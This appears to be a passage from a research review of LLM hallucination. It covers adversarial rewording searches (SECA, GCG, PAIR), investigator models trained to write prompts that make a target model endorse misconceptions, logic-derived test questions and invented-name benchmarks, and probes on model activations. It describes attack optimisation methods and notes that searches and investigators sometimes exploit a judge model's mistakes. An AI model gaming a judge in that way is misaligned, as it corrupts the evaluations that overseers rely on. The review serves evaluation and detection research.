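FailSafeQA contains long financial filings, and ANAH-v2 has easier questions about shorter passages on a wide range of topics. FaithEval, where the drops are generally largest, uses deliberately false passages. Sharma and colleagues found no general relationship between a model's size and its vulnerability, but they tested mostly small, fast models. It remains unclear whether larger reasoning models fail in the same way.

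The paper reports 100 questions per dataset, but every figure in this table is an even-numbered percentage. That would be very unlikely with 100 questions, so there were probably only 50. If there were 50, GPT-5-mini's 22% on FaithEval is compatible with a true rate from about 13% to 35%. Even the top of that range is far below 72%, so chance doesn't explain the drop.

The figures compare the worst wording found in a long search with a single attempt at the original question. The result is more accurately described as an upper bound on worst-case faithfulness, since a better search might find wordings that lower it further, although Sharma and colleagues call it a lower bound on faithfulness. Either description assumes that the judges are right about which questions are equivalent and which answers are hallucinations.

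### Are the rewordings really equivalent?

Liang and colleagues report an equivalence error of zero for SECA on all three models in the comparison with GCG, but they measured it with the same judge that had filtered the prompts during the search. Because the search discards prompts that the judge rejects, the result had to be zero or very close to it.

They also asked two people to decide whether the rewordings kept the question's meaning. Of the rewordings that the judge had passed, one annotator accepted 77% and the other 68%. The published statistics exactly match a sample of 52 pairs of questions in which the judge passed 31 and the annotators accepted 24 and 21 of those. With so few pairs, the true share of valid rewordings among those the judge passes could plausibly be anywhere from about a half to nearly nine-tenths.

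If the same proportions hold for successful attacks, SECA's 80.3% on Llama-3-3B would fall to between 54% and 62%, not far above the 48.2% for the original wording. On Qwen-2.5-7B, its 36.9% would fall to between 25% and 29%, still more than double the original 10.2%. This correction is crude, and it is too harsh because some questions with an invalid rewording would have failed in their original form anyway. But it may also be too lenient, because the search selects rewordings that make the wrong answer more likely, and subtly changing the question is an effective way to do that. In the maize example, asking for the "most significant progenitor" implies that maize has several, which the original question does not.

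Liang and colleagues consider the agreement between the judge and the annotators reasonably strong. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.74 between the judge and one annotator and 0.63 between the judge and the other. They also note that the judge never rejected a rewording that an annotator had accepted, but that error would only have made the search less effective. Accepting invalid rewordings is more serious because it inflates the success rate.

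Sharma and colleagues' judge did somewhat better. In a random sample of 150 examples, the two annotators accepted 82% and 89% of the rewordings that the judge had passed. The judge agreed with the annotators (kappa 0.68 and 0.64) about as well as they agreed with each other (0.63), so part of the error must come from the difficulty of saying exactly when two questions mean the same thing.

Even so, several of the attacks that Sharma and colleagues chose as examples are doubtful. One changes "the total number of shares of common stock" to "the total number per share of common stock", which makes little sense, and the model replies that it can't answer. Another changes a question about the initial suspected cause of an earthquake to ask for the leading theory. The passage describes a disagreement between two institutes, so MiniMax-M2.1 was arguably right to say that the passage didn't identify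 a leading theory.

An attack's measured success can depend heavily on how carefully the judge checks that the question is still the same. Sharma and colleagues tested GCG on FaithEval with two of the smallest models. With loose similarity filters, GCG made the models fail on almost every question, but the judge rejected at least 85% of these successes because the question had changed. With the strictest filter, it still rejected 60% for one model and 67% for the other, which left final success rates of 20% and 17%. The rates fit a sample of only 12 to 15 questions per model, but the pattern is consistent.

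### Are the failures really hallucinations?

A search that uses token probabilities needs a target text. Sharma and colleagues wanted one that would suit every question, so they chose "Unable to answer" for GCG, AutoDAN and the open-model version of SECA. These searches therefore look for prompts that make the model abstain. Abstaining is certainly a failure when the document contains the answer, and "Unable to answer based on given passages" is then arguably a false statement about the passages. But the model hasn't invented anything, and a user who sees that reply is unlikely to form a false belief about the subject.

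Sharma and colleagues used a language model to classify the failures. For SECA on open models, 56% of failures were abstentions, 21% involved misreading the document, 18% involved an invalid inference, and only 6% contained unsupported or fabricated content. A failure could belong to more than one category. They acknowledge that the target text makes abstentions likely, but say the attacks also cause other errors.

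Abstention is less common on the closed models, where SECA and PAIR optimise a judge's hallucination score without a target text. It accounts for 23% of the failures under both methods. Reasoning errors account for 29% under SECA and 36% under PAIR, while unsupported or fabricated content appears in only 11% and 20%, respectively.

For SECA on the closed models, the shares for the five categories add up to only 81%. Since the categories can overlap, at least 19% of the supposed failures didn't fit any of them. Some of these may be acceptable answers that the hallucination judge wrongly flagged. In the human check, annotators disagreed with 25% and 13% of the judge's hallucination verdicts, which suggests that such mistakes happen.

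The problem may be worse for attacks that optimise the judge's score directly. If the judge makes a certain kind of mistake, a search guided by its scores will tend to find inputs that trigger that mistake, and the same judge will then count them as successes. Sharma and colleagues checked a related problem, whether Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite is biased when judging its own answers. Its verdicts agreed with the annotators' about equally well for its own answers and for GPT-5-nano's, which is good evidence against favouritism. To test whether the searches exploit the judge's mistakes, they could compare its error rate on successful attacks with its error rate on answers to the original questions.

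FaithEval raises a different difficulty because its passages deliberately contradict common knowledge, to test whether a model follows the text it is given. One passage describes a facial tumour disease in Tasmanian devils as "non-infectious", even though it also describes how living cancer cells spread from one animal to another through bites. MiniMax-M2.1 repeats the "non-infectious" claim when it answers the original question. After PAIR rewords the question, the model correctly answers that the disease is a transmissible cancer. Sharma and colleagues still present this as a successful attack.

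Their definition allows this, since an intrinsic hallucination can be true. Companies that want a model to rely only on their own documents have reason to care about such failures. But ignoring a false passage in favour of what the model learned in training is quite different from making up an answer. GPT-5-mini's fall from 72% to 22% may include many cases where the model ignored a false passage, so it is weak evidence that rewording makes models say false things.

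The results on ANAH-v2 are easier to interpret, because its passages aren't deliberately false. There, SECA succeeded on 10% to 40% of the questions that the closed models had originally answered faithfully. For example, Gemma 3 1B, an open model, was given a passage about a former granary in Duisburg, Germany. It correctly answered that the building's "original purpose" was to be a granary. But when the question was reworded to ask about the "initial intent behind the creation" of the building, it replied that the aim was to transform the technology of concrete silo construction. The passage mentions that change as a result of the building and doesn't suggest that it was the reason for building it.

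## Search for questions a model answers with inventions

Searches over tokens and wordings find few fabricated answers because they start from questions the model can already answer. A search for fabrications has to change what is asked. The original answer then no longer applies, so the researcher needs another way to tell right answers from wrong ones.

### Training a model to write the prompts

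In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) trained a language model, the investigator, to write prompts that make a target model behave in a specified way. For hallucination, the behaviour was endorsing a popular misconception. They made 3,600 target claims from wrong answers in TruthfulQA, a benchmark of such misconceptions. One claim is that matadors wave red capes because red angers bulls. The target was Llama-3.1 8B, a small open model, which also judged whether each reply supported the claim.

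Going straight from a claim to a prompt worked poorly in early experiments, so Li and colleagues split the job in two. One investigator writes a reply y that the judge would accept as supporting the claim, and another writes a prompt x that should make the target give that reply. Their rewards are

log P_judge(yes | y) and log P_target(y | x)

The second is the quantity that Yao and colleagues maximised by swapping tokens. But a trained investigator can write a prompt for a new claim without a fresh search, and its prompts are mostly in ordinary language. The prompt-writing investigator learns in three steps:

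1. It trains on a large set of prompts and the target's replies to them, learning to predict the prompt from the reply.
2. It writes several prompts for each desired reply. The software compares them in pairs and trains the investigator to favour whichever makes the reply more probable.
3. It repeats the second step with a penalty on prompts that its earlier versions were likely to write.

Without the penalty, the investigator can settle on a single trick, such as asking the target to repeat a sentence. The penalty changes the reward to log P_target(y | x) − 0.1 × log q(x | y), where q is the probability that the earlier versions would write x. If log q is −5 for a familiar prompt and −60 for an unusual one, the penalty term adds 0.5 to the familiar prompt's reward and 6 to the unusual one's. The unusual prompt can then get a higher reward even if it makes the reply 240 times less probable.

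For 85% of the claims, at least one of 25 prompts made Llama endorse the misconception. With 75 prompts from three rounds of training, this rose to 93%. One successful prompt was a question about what "visual and auditory cues" matadors use to provoke the bull. Llama's answer was that the cape's movement and colour stimulate the bull's instinct to charge.

An average success rate of about 7% per prompt could be enough to produce 85% when only one of 25 prompts has to succeed. The first training stage reached 81.7%, so optimising the reward added less than four points. Li and colleagues compared the result only with earlier stages of their own training, so we can't tell how many of the misconceptions Llama would have endorsed if asked TruthfulQA's own questions 25 times each.

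Using Llama as its own judge is less of a problem than it seems because the judge only has to decide whether a reply supports a given claim, not whether the claim is true. Still, Li and colleagues sometimes saw investigators exploit a judge's mistakes.

### Learning from the target's mistakes

An investigator model doesn't need special training if it is shown the target's past errors. In *Adaptively evaluating models with task elicitation*, Brown, Balehannina and colleagues (2025) first have the target answer a multiple-choice test and write out its reasoning. For hallucination, the test is again TruthfulQA. Another model, the evaluator, reads a sample of the right and wrong answers, proposes a possible weakness, and writes a new question to test for it. A judge model then checks that the question is correct, relevant and hard, and rejects 40% to 70% of the proposed questions. A similarity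 check removes another 20% to 50% for being too close to existing questions. The target answers the remaining questions, and the evaluator revises its proposal and tries again.

On a legal reasoning test, the evaluator wrote much harder questions when it knew which of the target's answers were wrong, and even harder ones when it could also read the target's written reasoning. On TruthfulQA, access to the reasoning made no difference, perhaps because the wrong answer already reveals the misconception.

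Strong evaluators easily wrote TruthfulQA-style questions that GPT-4o-mini got wrong. Questions written for a strong model usually made weaker ones fail too. The method also describes each weakness in plain English, for example that the target has trouble with historical events surrounded by myths, or with answer options that are true only in limited contexts. Another researcher can test such a description on new questions, which is hard to do with a string of odd tokens. In the version published in November 2025, *Adaptively profiling models with task elicitation*, Brown and colleagues report that OpenAI's o3-mini is prone to hallucinate when the prompt repeats a fabrication.

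The questions are less reliable. One is about the shape of a falling raindrop, and its options are a teardrop, a hamburger bun, a cylinder, and "different shapes". The bun is presumably the intended answer, but small drops are round and only larger ones flatten, so "different shapes" is defensible. Brown and colleagues had 20 people check 20 questions, and the majority agreed with the judge every time. A sample of that size can't rule out an error rate of up to about 14%. Flawed questions would also be more common among the target's apparent failures than among all the questions, because a wrong answer key counts a correct answer as a failure.

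Neither of these searches really targets fabricated answers. TruthfulQA collects falsehoods that people believe and write down, so a model may well have learned them from its training text. Brown and colleagues use a multiple-choice format, which leaves the model no room to invent anything, and by "hallucinations" they mean reasoning errors and shortcuts.

### Deriving the answer by logic

If a researcher builds each question from known facts, no judge has to work out the right answer. *Drowzee* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced a tool that does this, and *Detecting LLM Fact-conflicting Hallucinations Enhanced by Temporal-logic-based Reasoning* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2025) extended it to questions about dates. The later version starts with about 1.6 million facts from Wikipedia and its sister database Wikidata. Each fact links two things by a relation, such as a person to their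 place of birth.

Logical rules then derive new facts. For example, if elephants are bigger than horses and horses are bigger than cats, then elephants are bigger than cats. Other rules reverse a relation, negate it or combine several. A template turns each derived fact into a yes-or-no question, and a language model corrects the grammar. The model under test has to answer "Yes", "No" or "I don't know" and list the knowledge it used.

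Questions about dates need some arithmetic. Suppose something lasted from year s to year e. It was going on at some point between a and b years after year t exactly when

s − b ≤ t ≤ e − a

The original series of the cartoon *Ben 10* ran from 2005 to 2008, so it aired one to three years after year t only if t is between 2002 and 2007. A model asked whether the series aired one to three years after 2000 should therefore answer no. Claude 3.5 answered yes, giving the correct dates but asserting that they fell between 2001 and 2003.

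Li, Song and colleagues tested nine models, all now outdated. On 7,200 questions without date logic, hallucination rates ranged from 24.7% for GPT-4 to 59.8%, with GPT-4o at 28.1%. On the date questions, the rates ranged from 16.7% to 39.2%. On average, about half of the failures on the questions without date logic involved faulty inference and 42% involved wrong facts. In one case classed as wrong knowledge, the researchers gave GPT-3.5 an undated list of wildfires from 2023 and asked whether the North African fires came first. The model said yes, because those fires were first on the list.

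The rules can produce wrong answers, though. The negation rule treats a fact as false if it is missing from Wikidata, which is far from complete. Reversing a relation isn't always valid either. For example, "Honolulu is the birthplace of Barack Obama" becomes false if the two names are swapped. Someone has to decide which rules suit which relations.

Even a published example has a wrong answer key. The tool starts from the fact that Crohn's disease and Huntington's disease can share symptoms, and derives "no" as the answer to whether they have different symptoms. But two diseases can share some symptoms and differ in others, as these do, so a model that correctly answered "yes" would contradict the key.

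Grading adds more errors. The software extracts the facts and relations from the model's explanation, compares them with those in the answer key, and counts a hallucination if the overlap is below 0.8. The overlap is the number of shared items divided by the number of distinct items across both lists. If the key has four items and the model gives all four plus two others that are true, the overlap is 4/6, or 0.67, and the software counts a hallucination. Li, Song and colleagues estimate that 99.6% of the hallucinations they flag are real, but they base this on the same 270 responses they used to choose the cut-off. The reported rates are therefore probably too high. They also depend on how often a model abstains, because "I don't know" counts as correct.

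### Invented names and planted details

A made-up name gives a simpler test, because any specific description of the thing must be false. Gao and colleagues used this approach when they asked about "volor pri octacap". HalluLens, a benchmark by Bang and colleagues (2025), builds such questions in bulk. One set scrambles the names of real animals, plants, bacteria and medicines into new ones. For another, language models invent businesses, products and events, and a web search helps remove any that exist. The benchmark measures how often the tested model accepts that these things are real when asked for information about them.

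Since software can generate new names for every test, a developer can't train a model to recognise them in advance. The main risk is that an invented name may belong to something real, or be so close to a real name that the model reasonably treats it as a misspelling. Researchers also have to look inside the model to find out whether it failed to detect that a name was unfamiliar or detected this and answered anyway, because a fabricated description could result from either.

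Omar and colleagues (2025, *Communications Medicine*) wrote 300 short patient histories, each with one made-up laboratory test, clinical sign or disease among true details, and had physicians check them. They counted a hallucination when a model elaborated on the made-up item. Six models did so in 66% of cases on average, and in 44% when given instructions designed to reduce hallucination. GPT-4o did best, with its rate falling from 53% to 23%. Setting the temperature to zero, which makes a model pick its most likely token every time, did not significantly reduce hallucinations, so random token choices don't explain the errors.

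The drop from 53% to 23% suggests that GPT-4o could often have avoided the error but didn't by default. That fits Kalai and colleagues' view that models guess partly because of how developers reward them. But an instruction to be careful might also make a model reject obscure real tests. A fair comparison would include real tests as obscure as the invented ones and measure how often the model wrongly rejects them.

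### Is the model just following the prompt?

Liang and colleagues class prompts found by language-model agents as "meaning shift" attacks because the prompts often differ in meaning from the original question. That difference matters if the aim is to show that wording alone causes an error, but it matters less here, since a new question can have its own right answer. The more serious objection is that some of these prompts invite a false answer, so a model that gives one is only following the prompt.

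The objection is right about one of the examples that Li, Chowdhury and colleagues chose. To get Llama to endorse the claim that a vampire's bite turns people into vampires, the investigator wrote a first-person account of being bitten. Llama continued the account, explaining that an enzyme in the vampire's saliva rewrites the victim's DNA. Most readers would take this for a story. The reply counts as a success because it supports the false claim, but the model did roughly what the prompt called for. The matador prompt, by contrast, asks for facts and never mentions red, so a good answer would explain that bulls respond to the cape's movement.

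A question about a non-existent drug also has a right response, which is to say "I don't recognise that name." This is safer than flatly denying that the drug exists, because it may have come onto the market after the model's training ended. Inventing a manufacturer would mislead a person who believes the drug exists after misreading a label or seeing a fake advertisement.

Planted details are harder to classify because the right response depends on the task. If a doctor asks for a summary of a patient's notes, repeating the name of a made-up test is faithful to the notes, although a careful model would flag it. If the model also explains what the test measures or recommends treatment based on its result, it has added its own fabrication. Counting these two responses separately would make the rates easier to interpret.

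Drowzee's questions don't invite a false answer in this way. When its answer key is right, a wrong answer is a real error, but often an error in reasoning, as with *Ben 10*.

### How often users meet such questions

None of these rates measures how often people receive fabricated answers in practice. Li, Chowdhury and colleagues optimise prompts to produce failures, Brown and colleagues keep questions partly because they are hard, and the tests with invented names contain only questions about things that don't exist. Suppose a model invents an answer to half of the questions in such a test, and to half of the similar questions users ask. If one user question in 1,000 is of this kind, the model fabricates one answer in 2,000 for this reason, but if one in 20 is, it fabricates one in 40.

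Conversation logs could supply the missing number. WildChat, a public collection, contains about a million real exchanges with ChatGPT, and Li and colleagues already use it to train their investigators for jailbreaking. Researchers could draw a random sample of its questions, have people count those with a false premise or a non-existent name, and run current models on them. The count would be a minimum, since a reader may not notice that an obscure drug or court case is made up.

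## Linear probes that read hallucination from activations

Researchers train probes on a model's activations to find out whether it detected that a name was unfamiliar. If the model invents a manufacturer for "volor pri octacap", researchers can't tell this from the answer alone.

### Fitting the weights

Building a probe takes five steps:

1. Collect a large set of answers.
2. Label each one as true or hallucinated.
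3. Run the model on each answer and save the activation at a chosen layer and token.
4. Use most of the examples to fit one weight for each number in the activation.
5. Test the probe on the remaining examples.

There are two common methods for step 4. The simpler one subtracts the average activation of the true answers from the average activation of the hallucinated ones, which gives a direction d. The probe scores a new activation h as the projection d · h, and a natural cut-off is halfway between the scores of the two averages.

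The other recipe is logistic regression, which gives a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

Here w is the list of weights and b is a constant. Training adjusts both to make the correct labels as probable as possible, usually with a penalty on large weights so that the probe doesn't fit chance patterns in the training sample.

Suppose activations have only three numbers and there are four labelled answers:

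| Answer | Activation | Difference-of-means score | Logistic probability of hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | (5, 4, 1) | 10 | 0.88 |
| Hallucinated | (1, 0, 0) | 2 | 0.88 |
| True | (3, 4, 0) | 6 | 0.12 |
| True | (−1, 0, 1) | −2 | 0.12 |

The averages are (3, 2, 0.5) and (1, 2, 0.5), so d is (2, 0, 0) and the cut-off is 4. This puts the second and third answers on the wrong side. Logistic regression might learn the weights (2, −2, 0) with b = 0, which classify all four answers correctly. The second number can help even though its average is the same in both groups. It might track the length of the answer, and longer answers might also raise the first number. Subtracting the second number would then cancel out the effect of length.

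For a new activation (1.5, 1, 0), the logistic sum is 3 − 2 + 0 = 1, which gives a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or 73%. The difference-of-means probe gives a score of 3, which is below the cut-off, so it would classify the answer as true.

The two recipes also give different directions on real activations. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, used both to separate abstentions from wrong answers in Qwen3-1.7B and got directions 63° apart. The direction a researcher reports for a behaviour therefore depends partly on the recipe they chose.

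### Whose text, which token, whose labels

Ideally, the model under study writes the answers itself. Many researchers instead use paired examples, where a dataset supplies a true and a false answer to the same question and the model only reads them. In HaluEval, for example, ChatGPT was told to write the false answers. Such pairs are easy to collect, but a model may process a falsehood that someone else wrote on purpose quite differently from its own mistake. *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues, 2023) reports that probes trained on hallucinations that people created by editing correct texts did poorly on hallucinations that models produced themselves.

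The token at which a probe reads the activations also affects what it can detect. At the last token of the prompt, the model has written nothing, so a probe can only estimate the risk that an error will follow. At the last token of the answer, the activation can also reflect what the answer says. *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (2026) covers both positions because earlier researchers disagreed about which is more informative. A probe can also run on every token as the model writes, so software could stop the answer partway through.

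In a long reply, the last token may be far from the words that matter. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024) uses a language model to find the exact answer within the reply, then takes activations just before it, at its first and last tokens, and just after it. *Grounding Probes* (2026) instead averages activations over all the tokens of the response, and takes them from a second model that reads the text. The exact position isn't always critical, though. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) reports consistent trends for three choices of token across 12 models.

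Probes also need labels that mark which answers are hallucinations. Labelling answers by how many words they share with a reference answer takes little compute, but it penalises correct answers that are long or worded differently. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compares detectors' scores under these labels with their scores under a judge model's labels. It also documents consistent patterns in the length of hallucinated answers. If the labels depend on length, a probe can score well by detecting length instead of hallucination.

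### The first probes

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, compiled 6,084 true and false statements on six topics. They made most of the false ones by taking a value from the wrong row of a table, as in "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". They ran the statements through OPT-6.7b and LLaMA2-7b and used a classifier to predict from the activation at the final word whether each statement was true. The classifier was a small neural network with three hidden layers, not a linear probe. They trained it on five topics and tested it on the sixth. At the best of the five model layers they tried, its accuracy averaged 71% for OPT and 83% for LLaMA2, compared with 50% for guessing.

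The probability a model gives to a sentence was a much poorer guide, because it depends heavily on the sentence's length and on how common its words are. OPT gave "The Earth is flat" a probability about 18,000 times higher than "The world is round and rotates". Azaria and Mitchell tried to correct for this by comparing a statement's probability after "It is true that" with its probability after "It is false that", but this method was right only 56% of the time.

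Neither model wrote those statements, so the main result concerns falsehoods that a model reads, not ones it hallucinates. Azaria and Mitchell also tested the classifier on 245 sentences that OPT had written. Its accuracy was only 56% to 64%, depending on the layer. When they used some of these sentences to choose a better threshold, accuracy reached 71% at the best layer.

*Semantic Entropy Probes* (Kossen, Han and colleagues, 2024) uses semantic entropy instead of labelling answers as true or false. Semantic entropy measures how much the meaning of a model's answers varies when it is asked the same question repeatedly. A model that is guessing often changes its answer, as DeepSeek-V3 did with Kalai's birthday. The researcher samples ten answers, groups those with the same meaning, and computes −Σ p log p, where p is each group's share of the answers. The result is 0 if all ten answers are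 "Paris", and about 1.03 if five are "Naples", three are "Rome" and two are "Berlin".

Kossen and colleagues split questions into high and low semantic entropy groups, then trained logistic regression to predict a question's group from a single activation. The AUROC was between 0.7 and 0.95, and only slightly lower when they took the activation before the answer began. As a check, they gave the model a passage containing the answer alongside each trivia question. Llama-2-7B's accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and the probe's entropy estimates fell accordingly, although the probe had been trained without such passages.

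These probes detected wrong answers about as well as probes trained directly on correctness, and better on unfamiliar datasets. Sampling ten answers and computing their semantic entropy was still more accurate, but takes about ten times as much computation. Both methods miss wrong answers that the model gives every time, because semantic entropy is zero when all the answers agree.

### Invented names in long answers

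Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, studied answers several paragraphs long, where a model may mix real details with invented ones. They asked models for as many specific names, dates and citations as possible. Claude 4 Sonnet then searched the web for each detail and labelled it supported, not supported or lacking sufficient information.

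The labels are noisy. A person who checked 50 of them agreed with 84%. When Obeso and colleagues inserted 904 errors into Wikipedia passages, the labelling system detected 81% of them but also flagged 16% of the unaltered details. They also counted "insufficient information" as hallucinated, so a real person with little presence online could be labelled the same way as an invented one.

The probe applies logistic regression to the activation at every token and gives each name or date the highest score among its tokens. A false detail may be only partly wrong, as when the error in "born in 2002" is only in the last two digits. So although the probe is first trained to give every token in a false detail a high score, later training requires a high score on only one of them. A second version, the LoRA probe, also trains small additions to the model's own layers, so it changes the activations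 as well as reading them.

The table shows AUROC on text written by Llama-3.3-70B. Perplexity measures how low a probability the model assigned to the tokens it wrote, and entropy measures how widely it spread probability over possible next tokens.

| Method | LongFact (long factual answers) | HealthBench (long medical answers) | TriviaQA (short answers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.81 |
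| Entropy | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| Linear probe | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| LoRA probe | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.98 |

The probes' advantage over methods that take little compute is large for long answers but less reliable for short ones. On TriviaQA with the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, plain entropy scored 0.94 and the linear probe 0.92. Obeso and colleagues didn't include the rarity of a name among their baselines, which is unfortunate given how they treated details that Claude couldn't verify.

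Even a probe with an AUROC of 0.90 makes many mistakes. On LongFact, the LoRA probe catches 72% of hallucinated details when it also wrongly flags 10% of the real ones. If a model invents 20 of the 100 details in an answer, the probe would catch about 14 and wrongly flag 8. If the model invents only 5, the probe would catch 3 or 4 and wrongly flag 9 or 10. Obeso and colleagues consider this too unreliable for practical use.

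Their probes also worked on text by other models, usually losing only 0.02 to 0.04 in AUROC. A model can apparently recognise many of the errors in another model's text just by reading it. The probes may therefore depend little on how the other model came to write the text.

Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, applied similar probes to Gemma-3-12B. Their classifier, which uses activations from across a whole claim, had an AUROC of 0.94 on validation data where Gemini 2.5 Pro had already marked the claims. In actual use, another probe had to find the claims first, and the two probes together caught 56% of hallucinations, with 85% of their flags correct. Even so, a system that used the probes to flag and correct claims reduced hallucination by 58%.

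### Do nonlinear probes do better?

A linear probe only computes a weighted sum of activations, while a small neural network can also detect combinations, such as one activation being high only when another is low. Liang and Wang (2025), in *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, trained such a network on labelled answers like those of Obeso and colleagues. They report an AUROC of 0.953 on LongFact, compared with 0.902 for a linear probe, and 0.922 compared with 0.834 on TriviaQA. On HealthBench the linear probe did slightly better, with 0.965 compared with 0.955.

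These figures are hard to trust. For every probe and dataset, the AUROC and the accuracy are identical to four decimal places, which would almost never happen because they are different quantities. Perplexity has an AUROC of 0.30 on TriviaQA answers from Llama-3.1-8B, while Obeso and colleagues measured 0.90 for the same model and dataset. A value that low means perplexity usually ranks the answers in the wrong order, which suggests an error in the calculation or the labels.

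Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, found no benefit from a nonlinear probe. Across three models and three datasets, logistic regression with a strong penalty on large weights had an average score of 0.952, and a neural network scored within 0.002 of that. Averaging the predictions from five layers raised the score only to 0.954. Perplexity scored 0.53, and answer length scored between 0.51 and 0.61.

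These scores are among the highest for any hallucination probe, but Lee and colleagues obtained them on pairs of supplied true and false answers. In a small pilot, they applied their difference-of-means direction to answers that a Qwen model had written itself, and the AUROC was 0.477, no better than guessing. A probe trained on the model's own answers might have done better, but the direction that separates supplied falsehoods from supplied truths evidently doesn't mark the model's own errors. The supplied true and false answers might also differ in ways other than length, so a classifier given only their words would be a stricter baseline.

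The title describes the signal as a "mean shift", meaning the difference between the class averages. Projecting onto that direction alone gives 0.834, and removing it from the activations reduces detection to 0.499. That drop is almost guaranteed. In the four-answer example, d involves only the first number. Deleting that number leaves the two groups with the same average, and no weighted sum of the other two numbers can separate them, even though d alone had sorted only half of the answers correctly. The gap between 0.834 and 0.952 is more informative because it shows how much the full set of weights adds to the simple difference.

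### What the question gives away

Before the model starts its answer, everything a probe can learn comes from the question, so a fair baseline is a classifier that sees the question but not the activations. Kazei wrote 784 questions about well-known facts, obscure facts and events after the models' training data ended, and compared each probe with the best of four such baselines. These used the question's words, its subject area, its expected difficulty, and simple features such as its length.

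The probe beat the best baseline by only 2.4 percentage points at predicting whether Qwen3-1.7B would answer correctly, which is less than the variation between test splits. At predicting whether the model would abstain or give a wrong answer, it beat the best baseline by 7.4 points on Qwen and 16.3 on Gemma 2 2B. Those activations contain more information about whether the model will abstain than about whether it will answer correctly.

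Unlike the other two models, Llama 3.2 3B had activations that improved the prediction of correctness by 21 to 25 points on two public trivia datasets. Kazei points out that a stage of Llama 3's post-training taught it to decline questions it would otherwise get confidently wrong, and that the published reports on the other two models describe nothing similar.

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports a similarly small gain on logic problems. Activations greatly improved prediction over token probabilities alone, but added only about 0.05 to the AUROC once the baseline included facts about each problem, such as its length and proof depth.

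### What a high score proves

If a probe scores well on new examples, a linear rule can recover the label from the activations. Later layers may still not use that information to produce the model's output, and testing whether they do requires steering.

A high score also does not prove that the information is about truth. Kossen and colleagues found that their probes did suspiciously well with Llama-2-7B on the biomedical question set BioASQ, even in early layers. Many of its questions have yes-or-no answers, which limits how much the sampled answers can differ in meaning, so the probe could apparently score well just by recognising yes-or-no questions.

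Researchers often check a probe by shuffling the labels and retraining it. Azaria and Mitchell's classifier fitted 86.4% of its training examples with real labels but 62.5% with shuffled ones, so it couldn't simply memorise them all. Lee and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.500 with random labels, the chance level expected. But shuffling also breaks the link between the labels and length or question type, so it can't rule out a probe that reads those cues.

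Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a more demanding check. In their control task, each word gets a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears, so a probe can succeed only by recognising the word and memorising its label. They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. For identifying parts of speech in an older language model, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, while a neural network probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The neural network's real score was no better evidence about the activations, since it could do nearly as well on arbitrary labels.

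Selectivity depends on the activations as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on a control task fell substantially when the activations came from a model with random weights, so selectivity partly reflects how easily a probe can identify the word from the activations.

Shuffling labels within groups can test whether a probe relies on a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses this test on probes that predict success from different positions in a model's written reasoning. It shuffles labels only among activations at the same position, so a probe that only detects the position scores as well as before. The probes all scored higher with the real labels than with the shuffled ones. For hallucination, one could group names by how often they appear in training text and shuffle the labels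 within each group. If the score stayed the same, the probe would have been detecting how rare the names were.

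## Whether one probe works across kinds of hallucination

Researchers use transfer tests to find out whether a probe works beyond the kind of hallucination it was trained on. They train the probe on one dataset and score it on another without retraining. Probes usually transfer between sets of similar questions but often fail when the task changes, and researchers disagree about what those failures mean.

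### How to read a transfer test

*Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026) describes training a probe to detect invented authors in citations and testing it on titles, venues and years. It gives the usual interpretation, that the fields share a hallucination signal if the AUROC stays high and that each has its own if the AUROC falls to about 0.5.

Neither conclusion is safe. A high score may come from something simpler that the datasets have in common, such as the model's uncertainty about the next token, so a fair baseline is a detector that sees only the output probabilities. A low score shows that this particular probe fails on the new data, but a different direction might still work on both datasets. Suppose activations have only two numbers:

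| | Hallucinated answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | (1, 1) | (−1, −1) |
| Arithmetic | (1, −1) | (−1, 1) |

A difference-of-means probe trained on trivia learns the direction (2, 2), which gives both arithmetic answers a score of 0, so it can't tell them apart. A probe trained on arithmetic learns (2, −2) and fails on trivia in the same way. But a probe trained on both learns (2, 0) and classifies all four answers correctly.

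The first number could be a shared hallucination signal, or each task could have its own direction and the joint probe could just add them, since (2, 2) + (2, −2) = (4, 0). Both descriptions fit the numbers, so a researcher has to test the joint probe on a task it wasn't trained on to choose between them.

Researchers also compare the directions themselves, using cosine similarity:

cos = (w_A · w_B) / (|w_A| |w_B|)

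The cosine between two directions is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions usually have a cosine within 0.03 of zero, so a cosine of 0.3 is small but well above chance.

Cosine similarity also counts weights that hardly affect a probe's scores. Take the probes (1, 3) and (1, −3), whose cosine is −0.8. If the activations have a variance of 1 in the first dimension and only 0.01 in the second, the two probes give most answers similar scores. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) therefore weights the calculation by how much the test activations vary in each direction. In this example, the weighting changes the cosine from −0.8 to about 0.83.

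In their experiments, the weighted cosine accounted for 98% of the variation in transfer scores, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. This is partly expected, because the weighted cosine equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, and a probe whose scores correlate strongly with a successful probe's should also succeed.

### The case for a shared direction

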